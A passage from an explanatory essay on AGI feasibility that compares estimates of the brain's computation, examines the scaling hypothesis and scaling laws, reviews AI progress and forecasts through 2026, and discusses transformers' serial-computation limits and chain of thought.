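| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Individual spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | 10 million |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

These figures are rough. The second row should probably be 10¹⁹, since Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations per synapse and 1,000 steps a second. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would need something between the second and fourth rows, which differ by a factor of ten million.

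Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, a level below which a model can summarise the details and still capture what happens above. Computers have it because their logic doesn't depend on the exact current in each wire. Predicting the large-scale flow of a turbulent fluid, however, requires simulating the small eddies too. If brains also lacked scale separation, emulation would fail, but we still wouldn't know whether some other design could be intelligent.

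Carlsmith compares four ways of estimating how much arithmetic would be enough to do the brain's cognitive tasks by any method, given the right software.

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting signals between neurons. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to model, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling whether each neuron fires gives about the same range. The estimate leaves out most of the chemistry inside cells, on the grounds that it can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that cells send. The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, but Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the range.

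Another method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computing power used to the size of the whole brain. Estimates based on image-recognition networks range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though Carlsmith describes some of the inputs as "very made-up". Estimates based on the retina range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on how much one thinks the retina does. A third method uses the Landauer limit on erasing information. At 20 watts, an ideal computer could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary operations a second. This isn't a strict ceiling for the brain, which may not work through operations of that kind. The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith reports estimates from this method of about 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ but hasn't checked them.

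Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. These figures estimate how much computation would be sufficient, and a better design than the brain's might need less. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts for the report, but warns that the way they were found may have favoured low estimates.

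### Dettmers's estimate, term by term

Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, arrived at a much higher number, about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and called it a lower bound. A neuron receives most of its signals through *dendrites*, branching fibres that can produce small spikes of their own. Dettmers therefore modelled each neuron as a miniature version of the networks then used for image recognition. Byrnes replied in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* (2021), which sets out the calculation:

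86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

- 86 billion is the number of neurons.
- 200 is the number of updates per second, on Byrnes's reading.
- 10,000 is the number of synapses on each neuron, and the 5 after it covers the five most recent time steps, whose signals may still be having an effect.
- 5 × 50 is the number of dendritic branches, five on each of 50 dendrites, and the final 5 again covers recent time steps.

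Multiplying these together gives a separate operation for every combination of synapse, branch and pair of time steps, or 62.5 million per neuron at each update. Byrnes thinks that can't be right. Each synapse sits on one branch, and the rest of the neuron depends only on a summary of what happens there. A program can therefore process the synapses and then the branches, adding 10,000 and 250 instead of multiplying them, which cuts the work about 240-fold. The program can also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which removes most of the factor of 25 for past time steps. Most synapses are idle at any moment, which saves roughly another factor of ten. Byrnes puts the combined reduction at about 50,000-fold.

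He also asked readers not to divide 10²¹ by 50,000 and call the result his estimate. He was criticizing one number, and he deferred to Carlsmith for an actual estimate. In December 2025 he added a note saying he was more confident in the criticism than ever.

The formula also wrongly treats every neuron as large and well connected, as Mishra's use of the fan-out does. Dettmers says in the same post that 50 billion of the 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with about 15 inputs and four dendrites. But Dettmers also leaves out protein signalling, gene regulation and much else that might add to the total. Many of these processes are slow, so a model wouldn't have to update them often. Complicated biology also doesn't always require much computation. Byrnes notes that neurons form intricate circuits to produce a steady rhythm, while a programmer can produce one with a sine function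 in a single line of code.

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computation wouldn't establish Dettmers's conclusion that runaway machine intelligence is unlikely this century. That conclusion requires knowing the minimum computation any intelligent system needs, and the amount needed to model a brain is closer to a maximum, because another design may need less. A commenter on *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* considers the reverse case, how long a person would take to simulate a computer. Someone working through a processor's steps with pencil and paper might complete one every few seconds, but nobody would conclude from this that people are billions of times less intelligent than a laptop.

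### What today's machines could run

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Carlsmith's central figure, and 100 of them match the top of the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ range. Dettmers's figure would take 1.1 million H100s, more than the largest AI site had in May 2026 but fewer than the total SpaceXAI was approaching by September. Dettmers expected a supercomputer that fast no earlier than 2037. However, this comparison overstates the performance of today's machines because it uses peak speeds, while Dettmers deliberately used a benchmark on which computers run far below their peak.

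These comparisons also assume that memory and connections don't limit performance, as Carlsmith stresses. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model needs only 1,000 H100s for its arithmetic, but its 8,000 terabytes of data would fill the memory of 100,000. The same problem affects any system that has to store every synapse separately.

Byrnes doubts that AGI requires copying the brain. He originally set a generous limit of about 10 gigabytes on what an adult knows, based on learning 100 bits a second for 25 years. He raised it to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Even the higher limit is about a hundredth of a bit per synapse. If that is right, most synapses are there to use knowledge in many places at once, or to keep spare capacity for learning, and a computer could store the knowledge once and fetch it when needed.

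He estimates that the computation would take no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run an AGI as capable as a brilliant scientist, once people know how to build one and have spent a few years refining it. This estimate is unusually low. When he wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 300 H100s. His figure relies on a reduction by a factor of perhaps 100 for using the brain's methods without simulating its cells, which he admits to stating "without justification". He also allows for 16 gigabytes of memory, so a system that needed 100 wouldn't fit.

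None of these figures includes training. A developer who owns enough hardware to run an AGI still needs the software, and producing that software may take far more hardware.

### Can every computer do what a brain does?

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains the other machine's rules. Ordinary computers are general-purpose in the same way, except that their memory is finite. The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is the unproven hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as the basis for brain emulation.

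If what a brain does can be computed, the layout of a chip can't determine whether a computer is able to do it. In a brain, billions of neurons act at once. A single processor can work out each neuron's next state in turn from the stored states of the others, then update the whole network. The result is the same, and only the time and energy differ. If one second of thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, a processor that does 10 billion a second needs about 28 hours to reproduce it.

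So the argument works only if the machine has enough memory and its users can tolerate the delay. A system 100,000 times slower than a person couldn't hold a conversation. It also couldn't catch a ball, which matters under definitions of AGI that include physical work. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warn that a computable process may not be feasible to compute. Universality therefore doesn't refute Mishra, who accepts that a big enough cluster could overcome the barriers in principle. Nor does it refute Dettmers's later claim that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers", which rests on limits such as the speed of light and heat removal. It does rule out the stronger idea that flat chips or separate memory prevent intelligence however fast the hardware is.

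The remaining condition is that the brain is computable. Noise and continuously varying signals don't by themselves prevent this, because a digital model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise will behave as the original might have done. There is little evidence that brains rely on quantum computation. If they did, an ordinary computer could still reproduce the results, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful.

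Carlsmith assumes that computers can match the brain, but names several writers who deny it: J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose, and Miguel Nicolelis with Ronald Cicurel. Lucas and Penrose rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving facts about arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be following those rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Nobody could know that the rules behind their own thinking are consistent, and people's mistakes suggest that those rules may not be.

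Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill depends on having a body and on a feel for context that nobody can write down as rules. The argument was a serious problem for the hand-written AI programs of the time, but it applies less to trained networks, whose builders don't have to write the rules down.

Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that mathematicians deliberately made the theory of computation narrower than cognition, and that machines able to replicate us would need a new kind of computing. One of Kirkpatrick's examples is that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers. But when one set of axioms can't settle a question, mathematicians adopt stronger axioms that can, and a computer can use those too. Kirkpatrick also points out that neurons do more than transistors. A model therefore needs many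 operations per neuron, which the estimates above already allow for.

Uncomputability would also matter less for AGI than for emulation. If a task limits the length of the question and the answer, a computer could do it by looking up answers in a table that lists a good one for every possible question. Such a table would be far too big to build, but this means the obstacle to finite tasks is the size of the program, and a smaller program is not logically impossible.

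### Why the brain might still be the right benchmark

A better argument for using the brain as a benchmark is that we know little about intelligence, and the brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence. It has evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Dettmers argues that because the brain uses so much energy, it must be under heavy pressure to be efficient, and that animals have roughly as many neurons as their diets can support. Brains contain hundreds of types of neuron, and distantly related species share many circuits, which suggests that the details matter. A simpler network might lack some mechanism that makes general intelligence feasible with limited resources, and its builders might not find out until it stopped improving.

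Some people who expect AGI to need little computation take this possibility seriously. Byrnes thinks that if his estimate is a thousand times too low, the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed a principle the brain uses to save computation and used brute force instead. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. For those tasks, any machine would need roughly as much computation as the brain, however it worked. That would make Mishra's barriers relevant to AGI after all, but nobody has shown which tasks these are or that a general intelligence has to do them.

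Dettmers accepts that engineers need not copy every detail of the brain, and asks where to draw the line. Dettmers also objects that nobody can disprove the claim that better algorithms than the brain's are possible. That objection is fair, because the claim is vague. But the opposite claim, that AGI needs at least as much computation as a brain, would be disproved by a single AGI that used less.

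The main reply is that evolution worked under limits that machines don't share. Carlsmith notes that a brain has to fit in a small space, run on little energy, grow from a limited genome and use slow, unreliable parts, and that evolution can't redesign it from scratch. Byrnes suspects that the entire cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals. Computer signals travel far faster, so an AGI might not need an equivalent. Evolution has also had little time to adapt brains to science or programming, which are among the tasks people most want an AGI to do.

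These limits explain why a machine needn't be built like a brain, but the machine won't necessarily need less computation. The brain had to save energy, so it may use computation more efficiently than a data centre does. Byrnes guesses that leaving out irrelevant jobs such as smell would save only about half of the computation. A machine with a large power supply can be less efficient, so lacking one of the brain's mechanisms matters less if extra computation can replace it. Language models already write software and prove theorems without imitating neurons, so this kind of replacement is possible for at least some of the cognitive work people do.

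## What does "scaling is enough" assert, and how has it fared?

Even if AGI doesn't require copying a brain, larger transformers may not reach it. The claim that scaling is enough has several versions, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The usual starting point is a two-page essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever-cheaper computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to give computers an understanding of chess. General methods also won in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.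 Built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off.

Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. His essay never mentions transformers, and it compares methods without claiming that any existing one will reach AGI. If someone found a method that used computation better than transformers do, Sutton's argument would favour the new method.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, goes further. Gwern wrote it after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was a scaled-up version of GPT-2, with 117 times as many weights, yet it gained the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Gwern hypothesizes that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a huge scale.

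Gwern also suggests why size might produce new abilities. A small or briefly trained network relies on shortcuts such as memorising. It can memorise tens of thousands of sums, but not every sum on the internet. As the data grows, a table of remembered answers becomes too big, and a general procedure for addition takes less room and predicts the text better. Training then favours a network that has learned to add. With enough varied data, Gwern expects the same pressure to produce much more general abilities.

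The assumption comes in three strengths:

- Strong: the same transformer, trained the same way to predict text, will reach AGI if it is big enough and has enough data.
- Moderate: scale plus ordinary engineering, such as better training methods and tools, will reach AGI without a fundamentally new idea.
- Weak: AGI requires scale, but may require new ideas as well.

Few people have defended the strong form without qualification. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, came close in 2022 when he declared "The Game is Over!" in a post that Marcus quotes, but he still listed efficiency and safety among the remaining tasks. Gwern called GPT-3's design far from ideal and described such models as a big part of AGI but not all of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the moderate view in *Will scaling work?* (2023), giving a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together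 produce AGI by 2040. Marcus accepts that scaling may be part of the solution, which is close to the weak form, but thinks reliable AI will probably need "genuinely new ideas".

Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new idea. This makes the moderate form hard to test, because its supporters can describe any successful idea as ordinary engineering. A reasonable criterion is that an idea is fundamentally new if it replaces the transformer or the method of training models by making small adjustments to their weights.

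In 2026, AI companies' public claims are more often about when AGI will arrive than about what will be enough to build it. According to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elon Musk expects AGI by the end of 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives it about a 50% chance by 2030. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and found that more than half think AI could handle 80% or more of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expect that of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know more about forthcoming models than the public does, but they also have a financial interest in the company's success.

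### What a scaling law predicts

Confidence in scaling rests on a measured regularity. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow. Researchers often write such a *scaling law* as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The two fractions are the error added by having a finite model and finite data. Researchers find the constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their errors.

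In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted error is

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The efficient way to use ten times as much compute is to make both the model and the data about 3.2 times as large. The penalties then shrink to 0.0564 and 0.1182. The total error falls by 3.7%, to about 1.865, and the part that scaling can remove falls by 29%.

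The error L is on a logarithmic scale, so e^(−L) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the token that actually comes next.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted error | Typical probability of the right token |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1× | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 14.4% |
| 10× | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 15.5% |
| 100× | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 16.3% |
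| 1,000× | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 16.9% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 18.5% |

Each tenfold increase buys a smaller improvement than the one before, and it takes about a hundredfold increase to halve the removable error. Making only the model bigger would soon stop helping. With the same 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have an error of 1.85. (The constants are uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted them in 2024, and with their values ten times more compute lowers the error by 2.7%.)

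These predictions have been useful. Patel notes that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. But in a speech that Marcus quotes, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said scaling laws "are not physical laws", only observations that have held so far.

The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on correct arithmetic, and a larger model learns to do it, cutting the error on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average error falls by 0.0005, less than 1% of the drop from ten times more compute. A model can therefore have or lack an important skill with almost no effect on L. Gwern, who expected a great deal from further scaling, asked how anyone could "predict what emerges when" and had no answer. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that bigger models would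 not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

No point on the curve corresponds to AGI either. Patel wrote most of his essay as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic points out that models already predict the next token better than people do. If that were the test of general intelligence, machines would have passed it by 2023. Patel thinks a model whose loss fell to E could automate most cognitive work. That may be true, but it's a guess about what prediction requires, and the formula doesn't support it.

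### What developers have scaled since 2024

Until about 2024, scaling mostly meant *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, reasoning at the time of use, and systems that let models act as agents.

Patel's believer describes how reinforcement learning can build on a pretrained model. The model attempts a hard problem many times, and perhaps one attempt in 100 succeeds. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful one more likely. Once the model succeeds 90 times in 100, the developer moves on to harder problems. In 2023 the sceptic replied that such methods only brought out abilities the model already had, and that nobody had shown they could add new ones.

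A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before answering does about 100 times as much computation as one that writes 100. Developers can therefore improve accuracy without training a bigger model by having the model reason for longer when it is used, an approach called *test-time compute*.

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it run code, search the literature and check its own results. Several agents can also divide up a job or attempt it independently. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

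1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 500 attempts it is over 99%. This helps only if something can recognise the right answer. In mathematics, proof-checking languages such as Lean can do this by verifying every step of a proof written in them. Marcus made a similar point about test-time compute in February 2025. He argued that its successes came in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate plenty of verified data, and that it was unlikely to work as well on open-ended problems.

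These additions count against the strong form, since the companies no longer rely only on larger models trained on more text. Earlier results had also suggested that size alone was giving modest returns. Marcus reports that Musk's Grok 3 used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. Patel's sceptic notes that Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using an estimated five times as much compute. That is less surprising given the scaling law, which predicts that a fivefold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level would lower the error by less than 3%.

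The moderate form has fared better. Models still use transformers and still learn through small adjustments to their weights, and reinforcement learning is decades older than language models. The additions also match Sutton's essay closely. Trying many lines of reasoning and keeping the ones that work is a kind of search, and Go programs used reinforcement learning to learn from playing against themselves. Recent history supports Sutton's general argument more than it supports the idea that predicting text at a larger scale is enough.

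### The record to December 2026

The clearest results are in mathematics. The best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

AI has also solved problems whose answers nobody knew. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes many of them, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems like splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method always finds a split with at least 87.8% as many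 links between the groups as the best split has. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is *NP-hard*, which means no fast method can do it unless a huge class of other hard problems also has fast solutions.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper horribly written but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is hard to explain as repetition of the training data. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists who were also working on the problem rushed out their own milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof.

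Later in October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and described it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which in its original form says that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a simple estimate. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long and that no AI result with a Lean certificate has yet needed to be retracted.

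Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the circuits needed for a certain calculation, and that Anthropic's bound is stronger.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 physics research calculations with unpublished answers. One requires an agent to find a paper about five-dimensional black holes, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically without going wrong at the points where they break down. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day for this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. It still got 92% without internet access.

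Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they apply known techniques to new cases. Physicists also have to choose good questions and turn them into calculations. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of that process with 56 tasks that physicists drew from their own projects, which had taken about 270 days on average. Agents had to plan the research, carry it out and write a paper. To pass, they needed correct results and a paper that met every essential scientific requirement. The best of the 26 agent configurations passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. The best agents' main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition.

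The companies behind these results run their models on GPUs and similar conventional chips, so the results refute the claim that such hardware can't support advanced reasoning. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how the machine works. A sceptic could still say that mathematics is a special case, or that general intelligence needs something that proving theorems doesn't, but that argument about AGI needs evidence beyond the design of the chip.

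The record doesn't show that scale alone was responsible. Training methods, tools and the amount of reasoning all changed while the models grew. One old, rough estimate suggests that these other changes mattered a lot and that scale alone could not have been enough. Patel's sceptic extrapolated from scaling curves that training a model to write a convincing scientific paper would take about 10³⁵ operations. The largest AI site of May 2026, running at its theoretical peak for 100 days, would do about 6.5 × 10²⁷, or 15 million times fewer. Yet agents can already do some publishable physics from start to finish.

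These results also don't establish that AGI will follow. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts should help most with proofs and calculations that have definite answers, and many jobs have no automatic checker like Lean. How much the remaining weaknesses should count against transformers is a separate question.

### How the forecasters did

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what people had predicted. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

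| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
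| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has some interest in showing that the doubters were wrong. But he also scored his own forecasts and found that when he was wrong, he had usually expected progress to be too slow. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey in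 late 2025, reports that benchmark results had outpaced most near-term forecasts.

The errors arise partly because people misread the early part of the curve. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a forecaster sees the first rise and expects another two points, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

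Optimists have also been wrong. Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also depicted faster progress than has occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had depicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they predicted its economic impact better than its abilities.

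Forecasts of AGI still differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance that the panel will agree by 2050.

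The panel answered in April and May, before the breakthroughs in mathematics. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They relied most on a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mainly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will have AI systems good enough to replace all its human researchers.

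That forecast could come true even if scaling isn't enough. AI systems doing research could discover a fundamentally new idea, perhaps even a replacement for the transformer. Larger transformers would then have led to AGI without being able to become AGI themselves.

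## What might larger transformers still lack?

Critics of scaling say transformers have several weaknesses, which a better chip would not fix. Complexity theorists have proved that one of them exists, under stated assumptions. The others are differences between what models and people can do, and some of these have been shrinking.

### A fixed number of steps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 100 of them, before it makes a prediction. The layers have to run in order, although each one handles all the tokens at once. A model that answers immediately therefore gets the same number of sequential steps for a hard question as for an easy one.

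Some problems seem to need many steps done in order. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call these problems *inherently serial* in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, and give the example of Rule 110, which starts with a row of black and white cells and builds new rows beneath it. A new cell is black if the cell directly above it or that cell's right-hand neighbour is black, unless both of those and the left-hand neighbour are all black. The colour of one cell in the 1,000th new row depends on a triangle of about a million cells above it. Nobody knows a general method that is much faster than working down row by row. Extra processors can fill in a whole row at once, but they can't start row 500 until row 499 exists.

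Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called *TC⁰*. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, using AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. The circuits can get wider as the input gets longer, but no faster than some fixed power of its length, such as the square or cube.

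The proof converts the transformer into such a circuit. Each layer becomes a small circuit of fixed depth. Attention combines information from different tokens by taking averages, and majority gates can do the counting this requires. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, reaching about 20 bits for a million tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far greater precision than any real model uses.

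Showing that Rule 110 is out of reach also requires assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than *P*, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. Most complexity theorists believe this, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists it as an open question.

The theorem is also about exact answers for inputs of every length, so a real model might still handle short inputs or get most long ones right. Making the model bigger raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If each layer computed one row of Rule 110, a 100-layer model would reach row 100 and a 200-layer model row 200.

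### Writing out the steps

Models that reason before they answer get around this limit. Each token they write becomes input to the first layer, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow 1,000 passes through the layers. The 2022 proof doesn't cover this written reasoning, which researchers call *chain of thought*, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much it helps.

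| Written steps for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| n | 1,000 | Also anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1 million | Every problem in P, if the power is high enough |
| Unlimited | – | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

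The results in the last two rows rely on the transformer imitating a Turing machine, with each written token recording one of the machine's steps. The transformer finds the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape by looking back to the last time the machine was there. This construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

In experiments, transformers often do better when they write out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes small transformers that had to track five objects through a series of shuffles. When they answered directly, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. They were far more accurate when they wrote down the order after each shuffle.

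Writing out each step takes time and computation. At 100 tokens a second, writing one token for each of the million cells in the Rule 110 example would take 2.8 hours. If each token takes 400 billion operations, the total is 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A simple program on a laptop would finish in a fraction of a second. An agent can write and run that program, so the extra time and computation hardly matter for problems with a known algorithm. They matter more when each step needs the model's own judgement, as in a long plan or proof.

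A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, so it gets extra steps without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that loops can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Developers seem to be adopting the idea. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "lightly looped".

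### Can parallel chips solve serial problems?

Liu and colleagues go further with their serial scaling hypothesis, which holds that adding more parallel computation is not enough for many important problems, including physical simulation, planning and mathematics. They compare a large batch of easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one that takes the same total work. More processors speed up the batch, but the blanks in the hard puzzle depend on each other, so much of the work has to be done in sequence.

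Liu and colleagues also cite some practical evidence. On four mathematics benchmarks, a long chain of reasoning beat a vote among several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a control network with twice as many layers did better than one 16 times as wide. But they accept that their argument is about the hardest cases. Many practical cases may have parallel shortcuts or good enough approximate answers.

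This weakness of the model is also a hardware problem, because adding more GPUs can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. Liu and colleagues want processors that finish each step sooner, and mention Cerebras's wafers as an example. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) describes inherently serial models as close to the worst case for current hardware, since their operations are small and the chip sits idle while data arrives from memory.

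The brain is hardly better suited to long sequential computation. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a brain can perform at most a few hundred dependent steps per second. A 100-layer transformer writing 100 tokens a second runs through 10,000 layers in the same time. The steps aren't equivalent, but if a shortage of fast sequential steps ruled out general intelligence, it would be hard to explain human intelligence.

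### Learning after deployment

A person gets better at a job by doing it, but a model's developer normally freezes its weights before release. Anything the model learns on the job therefore has to stay in its *context* (the text it can currently read) or in notes it saves for later.

Steven Byrnes considers the lack of continual learning a fundamental gap. Someone who spends years in a new field gains concepts and skills they didn't have at the start. To imitate that progress, a frozen model would have to reproduce the whole process of learning inside its context, and Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people won't teach it to do this. His argument doesn't rule out turning later stages of training into a real continual learner, though he also doubts that this is possible.

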